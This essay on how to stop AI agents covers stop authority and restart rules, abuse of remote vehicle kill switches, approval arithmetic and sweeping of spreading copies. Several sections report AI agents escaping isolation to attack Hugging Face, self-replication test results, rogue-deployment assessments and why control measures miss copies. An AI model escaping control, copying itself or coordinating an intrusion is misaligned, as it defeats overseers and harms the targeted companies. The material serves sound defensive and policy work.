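The order was aimed at some users, but the company stopped all of them because it had no way to stop only those users. Similarly, if the police asked a carrier to stop its foreign drivers and the carrier did not know who was driving each truck, it would have to stop the whole fleet. Trucking companies had a partial solution in 2007, because their trucks would not start until the driver had identified himself. Checking the nationality of every user of an online service is much harder, and many people would object to it. Officials need to find out whether a company can carry out a narrow stop before ordering one.

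The two sides also disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient and who should judge it, and no law set out how to settle the dispute. Alan Rozenshtein argued in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had shown enormous power over advanced AI but had no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument. The outcome was fairly orderly, but that depended on Anthropic cooperating and being able to fix the fault within weeks.

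### Who should hold the power

The company that deploys an agent has the best claim to authority over ordinary stops. It knows what the agent is doing and what depends on it, and it can stop one instance within seconds without affecting anyone else's. Trucking works in much the same way, with the owner sending the command. The company also has a reason to take care because it bears much of the harm from a bad decision.

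A company has less incentive to stop its agent when the harm falls on others. If the agent sends customers misleading offers that earn the company money, the company may be slow to notice the problem. Perez makes a related criticism of the EU AI Act, under which the deploying company must judge for itself whether a system presents a risk, based on the supplier's instructions. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier before the public authority. He proposes that companies report serious incidents to both at once, and that credible evidence from them should oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision. The company would still make the quick decision, but someone else would have a reason to look at it.

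The developer has the strongest case for ordering a stop when the fault lies in the model. If a new version starts ignoring limits on payments, the developer can withdraw it from thousands of companies at once. Telling each company to stop its own agents would be slow, and some would not respond. But the developer may not know that one of those companies is a hospital, and the developer earns money while the model runs. It also has the most complete evidence about the model, which outsiders may be unable to check. Perez found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit them to delaying or withholding models under some conditions, but do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

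Outside evaluators could reduce reliance on the developer's word. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to employees' and a right to publish. These arrangements rest on contracts rather than law, and an evaluator who finds a danger can warn people but cannot order a stop.

Supporters of government control argue that a private company should not make the final decision when many people's safety is at stake. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes Lieu as saying that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Moran adds that AI should keep advancing, but people must remain able to control it. A government can also compel companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. When the Conficker worm spread from late 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers had to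 contain it through a voluntary coalition. One participant recalled that the group could not force members to do anything, because they would have left.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers part of this objection by naming the official, listing the measures and requiring an incident, which is considerably more than existed in June. The more serious gap is in the evidence, because the government would still depend heavily on what the developer reported about its own system.

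The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and opposes the bill altogether. It opens with an AI that is attacking air traffic control and the power grid and has locked its controllers out by changing the passwords on its own servers. An order to the developer would achieve little in that case. This is a good argument against relying on the developer alone, but a cloud provider or the data centre's operator might still be able to cut the AI off.

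Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The disagreement is therefore more about the conditions for using this power than about whether the state should have any. Perez would separate the authority to order a stop from the means of carrying it out. Each company that controls part of a system would have to maintain a working stop, and a public agency could order the company to use it to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency could also send orders to cloud providers and gateways. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and limit disruption to other users.

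This seems the most promising arrangement, and it resembles the one in Tennessee, where police could ask for a shutdown but could not trigger one themselves. Its main weakness is that it is slow. An AI agent can make hundreds of payments while an agency writes down its reasons, so the deploying company would still have to handle almost every urgent case.

Within that company, the authority to order a stop can depend on how much the stop would affect. Axios reports that MuleSoft's switch can halt anything from one request to a company's whole account, and the same employee need not be able to do both. Any finance clerk could be allowed to pause the invoice agent, because a mistaken pause would lose only a few minutes. Halting every agent in the company could require a senior manager, with a deputy on call at night.

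### Who may allow a restart

Somebody also has to decide when the agent may run again. Perez found no law that establishes who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need, and the Kill Switch Act sets neither a time limit on an order nor conditions for lifting it. A company could fix the fault and still have to wait for an official to lift the order, with no deadline for that decision.

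Perez proposes that a government order should expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. This is the reverse of a lease, under which an agent stops working unless its permission is renewed. The risk is that a stop could end too early, as when a timed brake lock releases before anyone has recovered the truck. But the agent need not restart when the order expires. The decision could return to the company, whose own restart lock would stay in place until someone there had checked the agent and was willing to sign the release.

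## Misuse and failure of the stop channel

When General Motors announced that OnStar would be able to slow cars remotely, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* (2007) whether the police could have the power to disable cars without criminals getting it too. Criminals are only part of the problem, as vehicles have since stopped wrongly because of a misused password, lenders' faulty records and a vendor's outage.

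### A fired employee and a colleague's password

In February 2010, more than 100 people who had bought cars from the Texas Auto Center in Austin found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. The dealership fitted its cars with GPS devices that could block the starter if a buyer fell behind on payments, or sound the horn if repossession agents thought an owner was hiding the car. CBS News' *Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man whom the dealership had fired, and said he had sent the commands using a former colleague's password. Drivers had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost pay.

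If the police are right, closing the man's own account would not have prevented this. An employer also has to change any other password a departing employee may know. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) says the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. A daily limit on how many cars one login could disable would have kept the damage small, and a dealership rarely needs to disable dozens at once.

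The dealership was also slow to recognise the attack. Staff at first thought the cars had mechanical faults, even though someone had been changing customers' names in the dealership's records and had entered the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 car. If the system had messaged the colleague each time that login disabled a car, staff would probably have discovered the problem on the first day.

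An AI agent that someone has stopped can look like one that has crashed. A former clerk who still knew a password for the control panel could halt a company's invoice agent before every payment run, and the IT department might spend weeks looking for a software bug. Shared keys stored in scripts are a particular risk, because they keep working after the person who wrote the script has left. The company should replace them whenever someone with access leaves, and every stop should produce a notice naming the person whose login was used.

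### Authorised lenders, wrongly stopped borrowers

American car lenders commonly used devices like those in Austin. By 2014, about two million vehicles had them, according to *Miss a payment?* (2014), a New York Times report reprinted in the Bend Bulletin. One borrower in Las Vegas needed to take her ten-year-old daughter, who had asthma and a fever of 103.5°F, to an emergency room, but her van would not start because she was three days behind on a payment. She had to pay more than $389 before she could drive it again. The lender disabled the van four times that year, although according to her payment records she was never in default.

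Lenders said that borrowers agreed to the devices and that many would not get a loan without them. PassTime, a leading manufacturer, said its technology had cut late payments from nearly 29% to about 7%. But borrowers had no way to override the devices in an emergency. The head of collections at a Louisiana credit union described a more careful practice. He tried to reach borrowers first, usually waited until at least 30 days of payments were overdue, disabled cars only at the borrower's home or workplace, and turned a car back on in an emergency. These are good safeguards, but they depended on one lender's policy.

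CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022), from the US consumer finance regulator, found that errors in the systems of companies handling car loans had led them to activate devices in borrowers' cars, even when some borrowers had paid on time. Some borrowers could not start their cars. Others heard late-payment beeps every time they started the car, often for several days. A warning normally gives people time to object, but here the warning itself did harm, because some borrowers may have stopped driving for fear that the car would not restart. Rechecking the lender's records would not have caught the error if the records were wrong. Borrowers needed a quick way to dispute the stop and keep driving while the dispute was settled.

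A software vendor could make the same mistake with a customer's agents by suspending them over a bill the customer has already paid. Vendors should therefore keep suspensions for non-payment separate from safety stops. An agent sending money to a fraudster has to stop at once, but a billing dispute can wait several days while the two companies compare records.

### Stop commands from strangers

In 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that flaws in a vehicle tracker made by the Chinese company MiCODUS could let an attacker follow a vehicle, turn off its alarms and send commands to cut its fuel (*MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)*, 2022). Paganini (2022), in *Million of vehicles can be attacked via MiCODUS MV720 GPS Trackers*, reported that over 1.5 million vehicles had the trackers. The owners were meant to control the fuel cutoff, but the equipment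 did not reliably check who was sending a command. CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting the flaws, which MiCODUS reportedly fixed.

In June 2025, CISA's *SinoTrack GPS Receiver* similarly warned that an attacker could track vehicles and, on some installations, cut power to the fuel pump. SinoTrack claims over six million installed trackers, according to Help Net Security's *SinoTrack GPS vulnerabilities may allow attackers to track, control vehicles*. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting these flaws either. But SinoTrack did not respond to the agency, so owners were left to protect themselves by changing the default password and hiding the device's identifier. Before buying a stop product, a fleet operator or a company with AI agents should find out how the vendor has handled earlier reports of flaws.

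In Poland, people have sent false stop commands on a large scale, using the "radio-stop" signal that applies a train's emergency brakes. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that unauthorised signals halted 25 passenger trains in four regions on 29 August 2023. Notes from Poland (2023) reported the arrest of two men accused of sending the signal three times on the previous Sunday. Railway staff had reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, though a leading cybersecurity website said a prank was more likely than sabotage. The Polish security agency ABW also describes catching a man as he tried to halt another train.

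The railway's spokesperson said that passengers were not in danger, so the main harm was delay. The system did not check whether the sender had authority to stop the trains. This lets a railway worker who sees an obstruction stop nearby trains without entering a code, but it also makes the signal easy to abuse.

An attacker may stop an AI agent as the first step of a larger attack. For example, a thief could halt the agent that checks a bank's transfers for fraud and then send fraudulent transfers. Every stop command should therefore carry a digital signature, and stopping a monitoring agent should trigger an alarm and start a replacement. The signature also has to cover the time and the agent's name, or an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again the next day or to a different agent.

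### Access through software updates

The Oslo transport operator Ruter tested two electric buses in isolation inside a mountain, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that Yutong had access to its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Ruter does not report that Yutong ever stopped a bus, and nobody was harmed.

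Ruter had no control over what the manufacturer sent to its buses. It began adding a way to isolate them from outside networks and to delay incoming signals, so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches a bus. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter would also introduce stricter security requirements.

Other countries checked their own buses. Denmark had 262 from Yutong, and a British investigation that ended in January 2026 also found that remote disabling was technically possible, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. England had about 600 Yutong buses. The British government considers the risk managed because workshops install the updates, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a government letter. This gives the operator more control over when an update arrives, but the manufacturer presumably still writes it, so someone has to check what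 it does.

A company that lists who can stop its AI agents would include the operators with a stop button but could easily miss access of this kind. The list should also include the model's provider, which may have to withdraw the model as Anthropic did in June 2026, and anyone who can update the runtime, since a faulty update stops an agent as effectively as a command does. The company could also adopt Ruter's delay as a precaution, running each update on one agent for a day before installing it on the rest. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, and the delay should never apply to stop commands.

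### One vendor's failure, many stopped customers

Intoxalock, an Iowa company, makes breath-testing devices that prevent a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. After a cyberattack on 14 March 2026, the company paused some of its systems as a precaution. The devices still worked, but service centres could not calibrate them, and a car will not start if its device is overdue for calibration. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Intoxalock had about 6,000 customers in Connecticut and estimated that 7–10% of them, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration during the disruption. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) put the nationwide number of people unable to drive in the thousands.

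On 18 March, service centres began giving devices a ten-day extension, except in Michigan and Washington. Calibrations resumed on 22 March, according to Intoxalock's status log (2026). The company's precaution may well have protected its systems, but it left some customers without a car. The missing safeguard was an extension that service centres could grant from the first day. This would have required states to accept that some devices might become less accurate in the meantime.

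Calibration is like renewing an AI agent's lease. Some Connecticut drivers have to calibrate every 25 to 30 days. If their appointments are spread evenly, each day of a vendor outage would affect only 3% to 4% of them. If thousands of companies renewed ten-minute agent leases through one vendor, an outage would stop all of their agents within ten minutes.

A second renewal service would help if it did not depend on the same cloud provider or login system as the first. Longer leases for harmless permissions, such as reading records, would also help. Automatically extending the invoice agent's permission to pay would be a mistake, because an attacker who wanted a misdirected agent to keep paying could then disable the renewal service.

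The cause of another mass stoppage is less clear. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working after their factory-installed satellite security system failed. Drivers reported sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Rolf, a large dealership group, suggested that someone might have stopped the cars deliberately, but no evidence of this had emerged. Rolf reset or removed the alarm systems, according to Heise's *Porsche in Russia*, and some owners got their cars working by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours.

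Porsche had suspended its commercial operations in Russia in 2022, but the security equipment was still in the cars. Owners needed a safe way to release their own cars. Disconnecting the battery is a poor substitute, since a patient thief could do it too. A company that buys a stop product for its agents should find out how it could restart them if the vendor went bankrupt or left the country.

### How many people should approve a stop

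Requiring a second person's approval would have made the Austin attack harder, but it would also make a genuine stop slower and sometimes impossible. Suppose three people hold keys to a stop channel. Each has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an attacker gets the key or the keyholder misuses it. Each is reachable 95% of the time when a genuine stop is needed. Assume for now that these chances are independent and that an attacker with enough keys always uses them.

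If any one keyholder can act, the chance of misuse is the chance that at least one is compromised:

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%.

A real stop fails only if all three are unreachable, so it is available with probability

1 − 0.05³ = 99.99%.

If any two have to approve, misuse requires two or three compromised keyholders:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

At least two also have to be reachable:

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 99.3%.

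| Approvals needed | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that a real stop is available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 99.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 85.7% |

Requiring two of the three approvals makes misuse about 100 times less likely, but it raises the chance that a legitimate stop is unavailable from one in 8,000 to about one in 138. Requiring all three is hard to justify, since one person on a flight could block an urgent stop.

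The choice between one approval and two depends on the costs. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful stop, *D* the cost of failing to make a necessary one, and *n* the number of necessary stops in a year. Two approvals are better when the reduction in misuse is worth more than the additional failures:

0.0294*W* > 0.0071*nD*.

If one stop a year is necessary, requiring two approvals is better unless a missed stop does more than about 4.1 times as much harm as a wrongful one. If ten stops a year are necessary, that threshold falls to 0.41 times.

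This leaves out the time a second approval takes. If the three keyholders' response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of three minutes each, the first response arrives after one minute on average and the second after two and a half. The invoice agent could make nine more payments in the extra minute and a half.

### Why independence is the weak assumption

The 0.03% figure holds only if compromising one keyholder makes it no easier to compromise another. But the three may use the same login system, open the same fraudulent e-mail or report to the same manager. If an attacker has an additional 0.5% chance of breaking into their shared login system, the chance of misuse under the two-person rule rises to 0.53%, nearly eighteen times the figure in the table. In the extreme case, where either all three are compromised or none is, the chance is 1% under every rule, and requiring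 a second approval causes delay without reducing the risk.

The second person's judgement may not be independent either, because a keyholder who trusts the first may approve without checking. Suppose an attacker with one key asks one other keyholder to approve a stop, and that person approves without checking a fifth of the time. The chance of misuse is then about 0.6%, even if the login systems are completely separate.

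Reachability has the same weakness. It might be much lower at night than the 95% average. If each keyholder is only 60% likely to answer at three in the morning, at least one will answer 94% of the time, but at least two will answer only 65% of the time. An incident can also cut off the keyholders, for example when a network failure disrupts both the agent and the staff's phones.

A company can make its keyholders more independent by choosing people from different departments and time zones and giving them separate login systems. One keyholder could work for another company. But a keyholder outside the finance department probably won't know whether a supplier's bank details should have changed, so the request for approval should include the evidence, and the second keyholder should check at least one fact independently.

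### Fewer approvals for slowing than for stopping

The same comparison of costs can favor requiring one approval to slow an agent and two to halt a fleet. In an invented example, a wrongful slowdown of the invoice agent costs $500 in delays, failing to slow it when necessary costs $20,000, and the need arises ten times a year. *nD*/*W* is then 400, far above 4.1, so one approval is better. A wrongful halt of every agent in the company costs $2 million, failing to make a necessary halt costs $5 million, and the need arises once in ten years. *nD*/*W* is then 0.25, below 4.1, so two approvals are better.

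| Action | Approvals | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow one agent or block its payments | One | Ends after 30 minutes unless a second person confirms it |
| Halt one agent | One in an emergency, otherwise two | A second person reviews an emergency halt promptly |
| Halt every agent | Two | The keyholders use separate login systems |

The 30-minute limit reduces the harm from a mistaken slowdown, but it could also end a necessary one too early, as the timer on a truck's brake lock could. For an agent that can move large sums, the block on payments should stay in place until someone has checked. In other cases, the company should prevent the same person from renewing the slowdown every half hour, since an attacker with one key could otherwise keep the agent slow indefinitely.

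The number of approvals required also has to depend on how many agents a person has already slowed. Disabling one car was routine in Austin, and the damage came from repeating the command more than 100 times. An attacker who could slow any agent with one key could slow every agent in a company, one after another, until almost no work got done. The company might therefore let one person slow up to five agents in an hour and require a second approval for the sixth.

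## Copies and sub-agents: where software differs from a truck

Unlike a hijacked truck, an AI agent may multiply before anyone stops it, because its operator, another program or the agent itself can start a second copy from the same files. Perez describes stopping agents as a *distributed* problem because stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

| Property | Truck | AI agent |
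|---|---|---|
| Number | One body | One instance or thousands, and the number can change during a stop |
| Location | One place, which GPS reports | Any server that can run it, or several at once, possibly unknown |
| Identity | A number plate and a permanent vehicle identification number | Often only an account or key, which several instances may share |
| Owner | On a register, and changes through paperwork | Whoever runs it, which can differ from copy to copy |
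| Awareness of the stop | None in the truck, though the driver or hijacker may expect it | The model can read about a planned stop and take it into account |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A hijacker can also expect a shutdown and speed up or cut a cable, so police already deal with opponents who plan around a stop. But an agent can do this planning itself, and so can every copy of it. Trucks also come in fleets, but a carrier that stops 450 trucks knows the number won't grow during the stop. An agent's operator may not know how many instances were running at the start, and more can appear before the stop is finished.

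How hard it is to stop copies of an agent depends on who runs them. The easiest case is one company running many instances of its own agent. Stopping them is harder when an instance has started helpers or scheduled jobs that outlive it, and harder still when strangers run copies of a model that its developer has published. The hardest case is a model that copies itself to machines whose owners have not agreed to run it.

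### Many instances under one operator

A company that runs every instance of an agent can usually stop them all by disabling something they share. Suppose ten instances are paying invoices for the finance department, each making a payment every ten seconds, with plenty left to pay. If an operator halts them one at a time, taking 20 seconds for each, they make 110 more payments before the last one stops. If the operator instead spends 20 seconds revoking the payment credential that all ten use, they make only 20 more.

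But even a single operator can lose track of its own agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's July 2026 security test in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived environments, so disconnecting one attacking machine would have achieved little. The company responded within its own systems, where it closed the weaknesses the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. When it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

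The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer checking on its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to unexpected behaviour in a security evaluation. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its records contained an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. The two companies used these matches to connect their investigations, four days after the disclosure.

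In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to pass messages. By 23 July, staff had reported every job using that family of research models as shut down, and the company had locked away the model files. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and shut down another version of the model that they had missed, even though OpenAI had built the model and owned the systems it ran on.

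Hugging Face deserves credit for stopping the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. The end of these runs and a lack of useful results sharply reduced the activity against Hugging Face. The end of a run worked rather like an expiring lease, because it stopped agents that nobody had yet decided to stop.

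### Helpers and jobs that outlive the agent

Stopping a truck's cab also stops its trailer, but the agents and programs that an AI agent has started can keep running after it is halted. Suppose the invoice agent has started a second agent to answer suppliers' questions and scheduled a program to retry failed payments at midnight. If an operator halts the invoice agent at six in the evening, the second agent keeps promising suppliers their money, and at midnight the program submits the twenty-third payment again.

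The record of launched tasks that Lu proposes would let the operator find both copies and sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a stricter rule, under which an organisation registers each copy or sub-agent when it is created and prohibits creating any without registration. Agents multiply too quickly for a person to judge each case, so people would have to write the conditions in advance. The organisation's rules could also make a particular person or company liable for whatever an unregistered copy does.

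Registration works best as a technical requirement for starting an instance. If the runtime gives a new instance its credentials only after recording its parent, purpose and expiry time, an unregistered helper can do very little. A written prohibition alone would depend on the agent following it. *Law at the Speed of AI* also suggests requiring registered agents to report any unregistered ones they meet. That could help, but hundreds of agents joined an attack together in the July incident, which is a reason not to rely on agents reporting each other.

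Copies of an agent also need a shared rate limit, so that the agent cannot get around its own limit by starting more copies. The proposal addresses a similar problem by limiting a whole group of agents as well as each member.

### Open models in strangers' hands

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer cannot stop these copies by closing a gateway or suspending an account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) points out that a developer also cannot patch weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. Users can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

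A stop order to the developer would therefore leave existing copies running. California's vetoed SB 1047 seems to have taken this into account, because its shutdown duty covered only the derivatives that a developer controlled. A government also can't dismiss open models as too weak to matter, because AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, depending on the measure.

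A model that cannot be withdrawn can also be useful. After the July attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the agents' activity with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A rule requiring every model to be remotely stoppable would have to avoid leaving defenders without a model they can use.

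When a harmful agent runs on an open model, the people best placed to stop it are those hosting it and those it targets. A cloud company can close the account renting the servers. If the copy runs on a computer in someone's house, the target can block its access, but ending the process would probably require the police.

### What tests of self-copying have found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, including the model's weights, application code and runtime, on other machines without human supervision. In one of the paper's test scenarios, an automated process periodically shuts down services to free up resources. An agent whose job is to keep a service available might copy itself simply to do that job, without any plan to escape.

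*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from 2025, measures four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The first five models tested succeeded at many individual tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. On the eleven *RepliBench* evaluations that AISI uses to track progress, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

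*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process on deliberately vulnerable servers. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's runs.

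The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves, since their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

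This is strong evidence that models can carry out the steps, but much weaker evidence that they could keep going in the real world. Each server had no defences and one weakness that was fairly easy to exploit, and the researchers told the agents which server to enter. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle. A larger Qwen model's success rate also fell along the chain, from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

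*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. It compares two 2025 studies, one of which gives weak evidence for the ability and the other, *RepliBench*, weak evidence against it. Neither showed a model sustaining its own replication while acquiring resources and evading detection. Air and colleagues' chain of copies provides some of the missing evidence, though nobody was trying to detect or remove those copies.

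METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could launch a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents works on its own and people neither know about it nor have allowed it. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact information and withdraw without notice, although METR said it had noted any redaction important to its conclusions.

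The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that systems at the time could not combine several such abilities over long periods in real environments. Part of that judgement is now out of date, because in the July attack OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated intrusion into a real company for days. However, OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so the incident is little evidence of whether a model could sustain a growing population of its own copies.

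### How thorough a sweep has to be

Suppose that copies are spreading and responders search for them at regular intervals. Between one sweep and the next, the number of copies multiplies by *g*. Each sweep then stops a fraction *f* of them. If there are *N* copies just after one sweep, there will be *gN* before the next and

*N* × *g* × (1 − *f*)

after it. The number falls only if *g*(1 − *f*) is less than 1, which means that

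*f* > 1 − 1/*g*.

If copies triple between sweeps, each sweep has to stop more than two thirds of them to reduce their number. If a team stops only 60% each time, the number left running still grows by 20% from one sweep to the next.

| Growth between sweeps | Share that each sweep must exceed | 100 copies after ten sweeps that each stop 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None (*g* = 1) | 0% | Fewer than 1 |
| 1.5 times | 33% | Fewer than 1 |
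| 2 times | 50% | 11 |
| 3 times | 67% | 619 |
| 5 times | 80% | 102,400 |

Sweeping more often helps because it leaves less time for growth. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. As a rough illustration, suppose every copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeed, as in the first-server tests of Qwen3.6-27B, so the number of copies grows by a third each hour. An hourly sweep then has to stop more than 25% of the copies to shrink the total. Over a day the number grows almost a thousandfold, so a daily sweep has to stop about 99.9%. Real growth would almost certainly be slower, since vulnerable machines with the right chips are scarce. Still, responders may take longer than a day to notice the copies, as Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

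The formula treats growth as the same for small and large groups. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine what happens if agents become better at acquiring machines by working together. Their model is

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*],

where *τ* is the length of one attempt to add agents, *p*(*N*) is the chance that a group of *N* agents succeeds, *κ* is the number of agents added per existing member after a success, and *μ* is the fraction lost during each attempt. The group grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

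Suppose each success adds two agents per member and the group loses half its members in each interval. The group then grows only if its chance of success exceeds 25%. A group of 50 that succeeds 10% of the time shrinks by 30% per interval, while a group of 500 that succeeds 40% of the time grows by 30%, even though its individual agents are no better. Somewhere between 50 and 500 agents is a critical size above which the group grows and below which it dies out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

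For responders, this favours one large sweep over several small ones. Cutting the group from 500 agents to 50 in a single operation would leave it shrinking by itself, while removing 50 at a time might let it recover between sweeps. It also means testing a few agents together cannot show that thousands would be safe, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number gradually in controlled environments and measuring how the group's abilities change.

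This is a toy model, not a forecast. It assumes that the supply of machines does not run out and that a large group loses members at the same rate as a small one. A large group might well be easier to detect, which would slow its growth.

### When not to slow down gradually

If nothing can create new copies, *g* is 1 and any sweep that stops some copies reduces the total. Stopping only 20% of the remaining copies in each sweep would reduce 100 copies to about 11 after ten sweeps. Operators should therefore remove the power to create copies before beginning a gradual slowdown. For the invoice agent, this means blocking new instances, helpers and scheduled jobs, along with any credentials it could use to rent more servers. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the block will only have delayed some work.

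Slowing the copying without blocking it is less effective. Copies that would triple between sweeps still multiply by about 1.7 if the operator halves their growth rate, so each sweep has to stop more than 42% of them instead of 67%. This assumes that the slowdown reaches every copy, but a rate limit in the company's runtime has no effect on a copy running somewhere else.

The earlier rule for choosing a graded stop also changes, because it was based on harm falling evenly to zero during the wind-down. If the agent instead keeps copying itself, and harm per minute grows exponentially to three times its starting level over the ten minutes, the total harm is about 1.8*hT* rather than 0.5*hT*. In the invoice example, assuming an abrupt halt would have stopped every copy, it becomes the better choice above about $420 of harm a minute, down from $1,520.

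A graded stop is the wrong choice when an agent can still create copies that the operator can't reach. Winding down the known copies over an hour gives the unknown ones an hour to multiply, and possibly a warning. Responders should revoke credentials, close accounts and disconnect machines as close to simultaneously as they can. The main exception is an agent that people's safety depends on, where a replacement should take over first. In all other cases, work left in disorder is probably less of a problem than having to chase a growing number of copies.

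### What people can still stop

A copy on an unknown machine still needs a processor, electricity and, for most purposes, access to other people's systems. Responders can take away different ones depending on how the copy runs. Crawley and Tanaka list three ways agents might multiply without permission: using stolen keys to run more agents on a company's hosted model, installing an open-weight model on someone else's computers, or copying their own weights to outside machines.

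Stolen keys are the easiest to deal with, because the company hosting the model can revoke them, which stops every agent using them. A copy that has its own weights does not depend on that company. Air and colleagues note that their copies needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete, so someone would have to find and clean each machine.

| Situation | Who could list the copies | What to cut first | What may escape |
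|---|---|---|---|
| Many instances, one operator | The operator | New launches, then the shared credential or model access | A forgotten version of the model |
| Helpers and scheduled jobs | The operator, if the runtime recorded them | New launches, then everything on the record | Jobs in other companies' systems |
| Open models run by strangers | Nobody | Rented servers, and access to the target | Copies on private hardware |
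| Copies on unauthorised machines | Nobody | Stolen credentials, and the infected machines' connections | Copies that nobody has found |

The computing power a copy needs is hard to hide completely. A large model needs powerful chips, and moving one of the Qwen models in the tests required transferring about 119 GB. But AI companies move files of that size every day, so a simple alarm would produce many false alerts. It would also miss some copies, because the agents did not always use the same method. Smaller models will also run on cheaper hardware. Off-switches built into chips might eventually help stop copies, but only on chips that include them.

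Revoking an agent's credentials works even when its operators cannot reach the machine it runs on. An agent on a stolen server cannot pay an invoice if the bank has revoked its key, though it may look for another key.

### Halting an agent from outside

A website's owner might want to stop a stranger's agent without access to its model or the servers it runs on. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested whether text on a web page could do this. Their KILLBENCH benchmark has 550 malicious requests, such as collecting people's personal details, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. They tested an ordinary text agent, one told to ignore any signal to stop, one that could also process images, and one built on a model without its safety training. The signals included a direct command and a legal notice citing real computer-crime laws.

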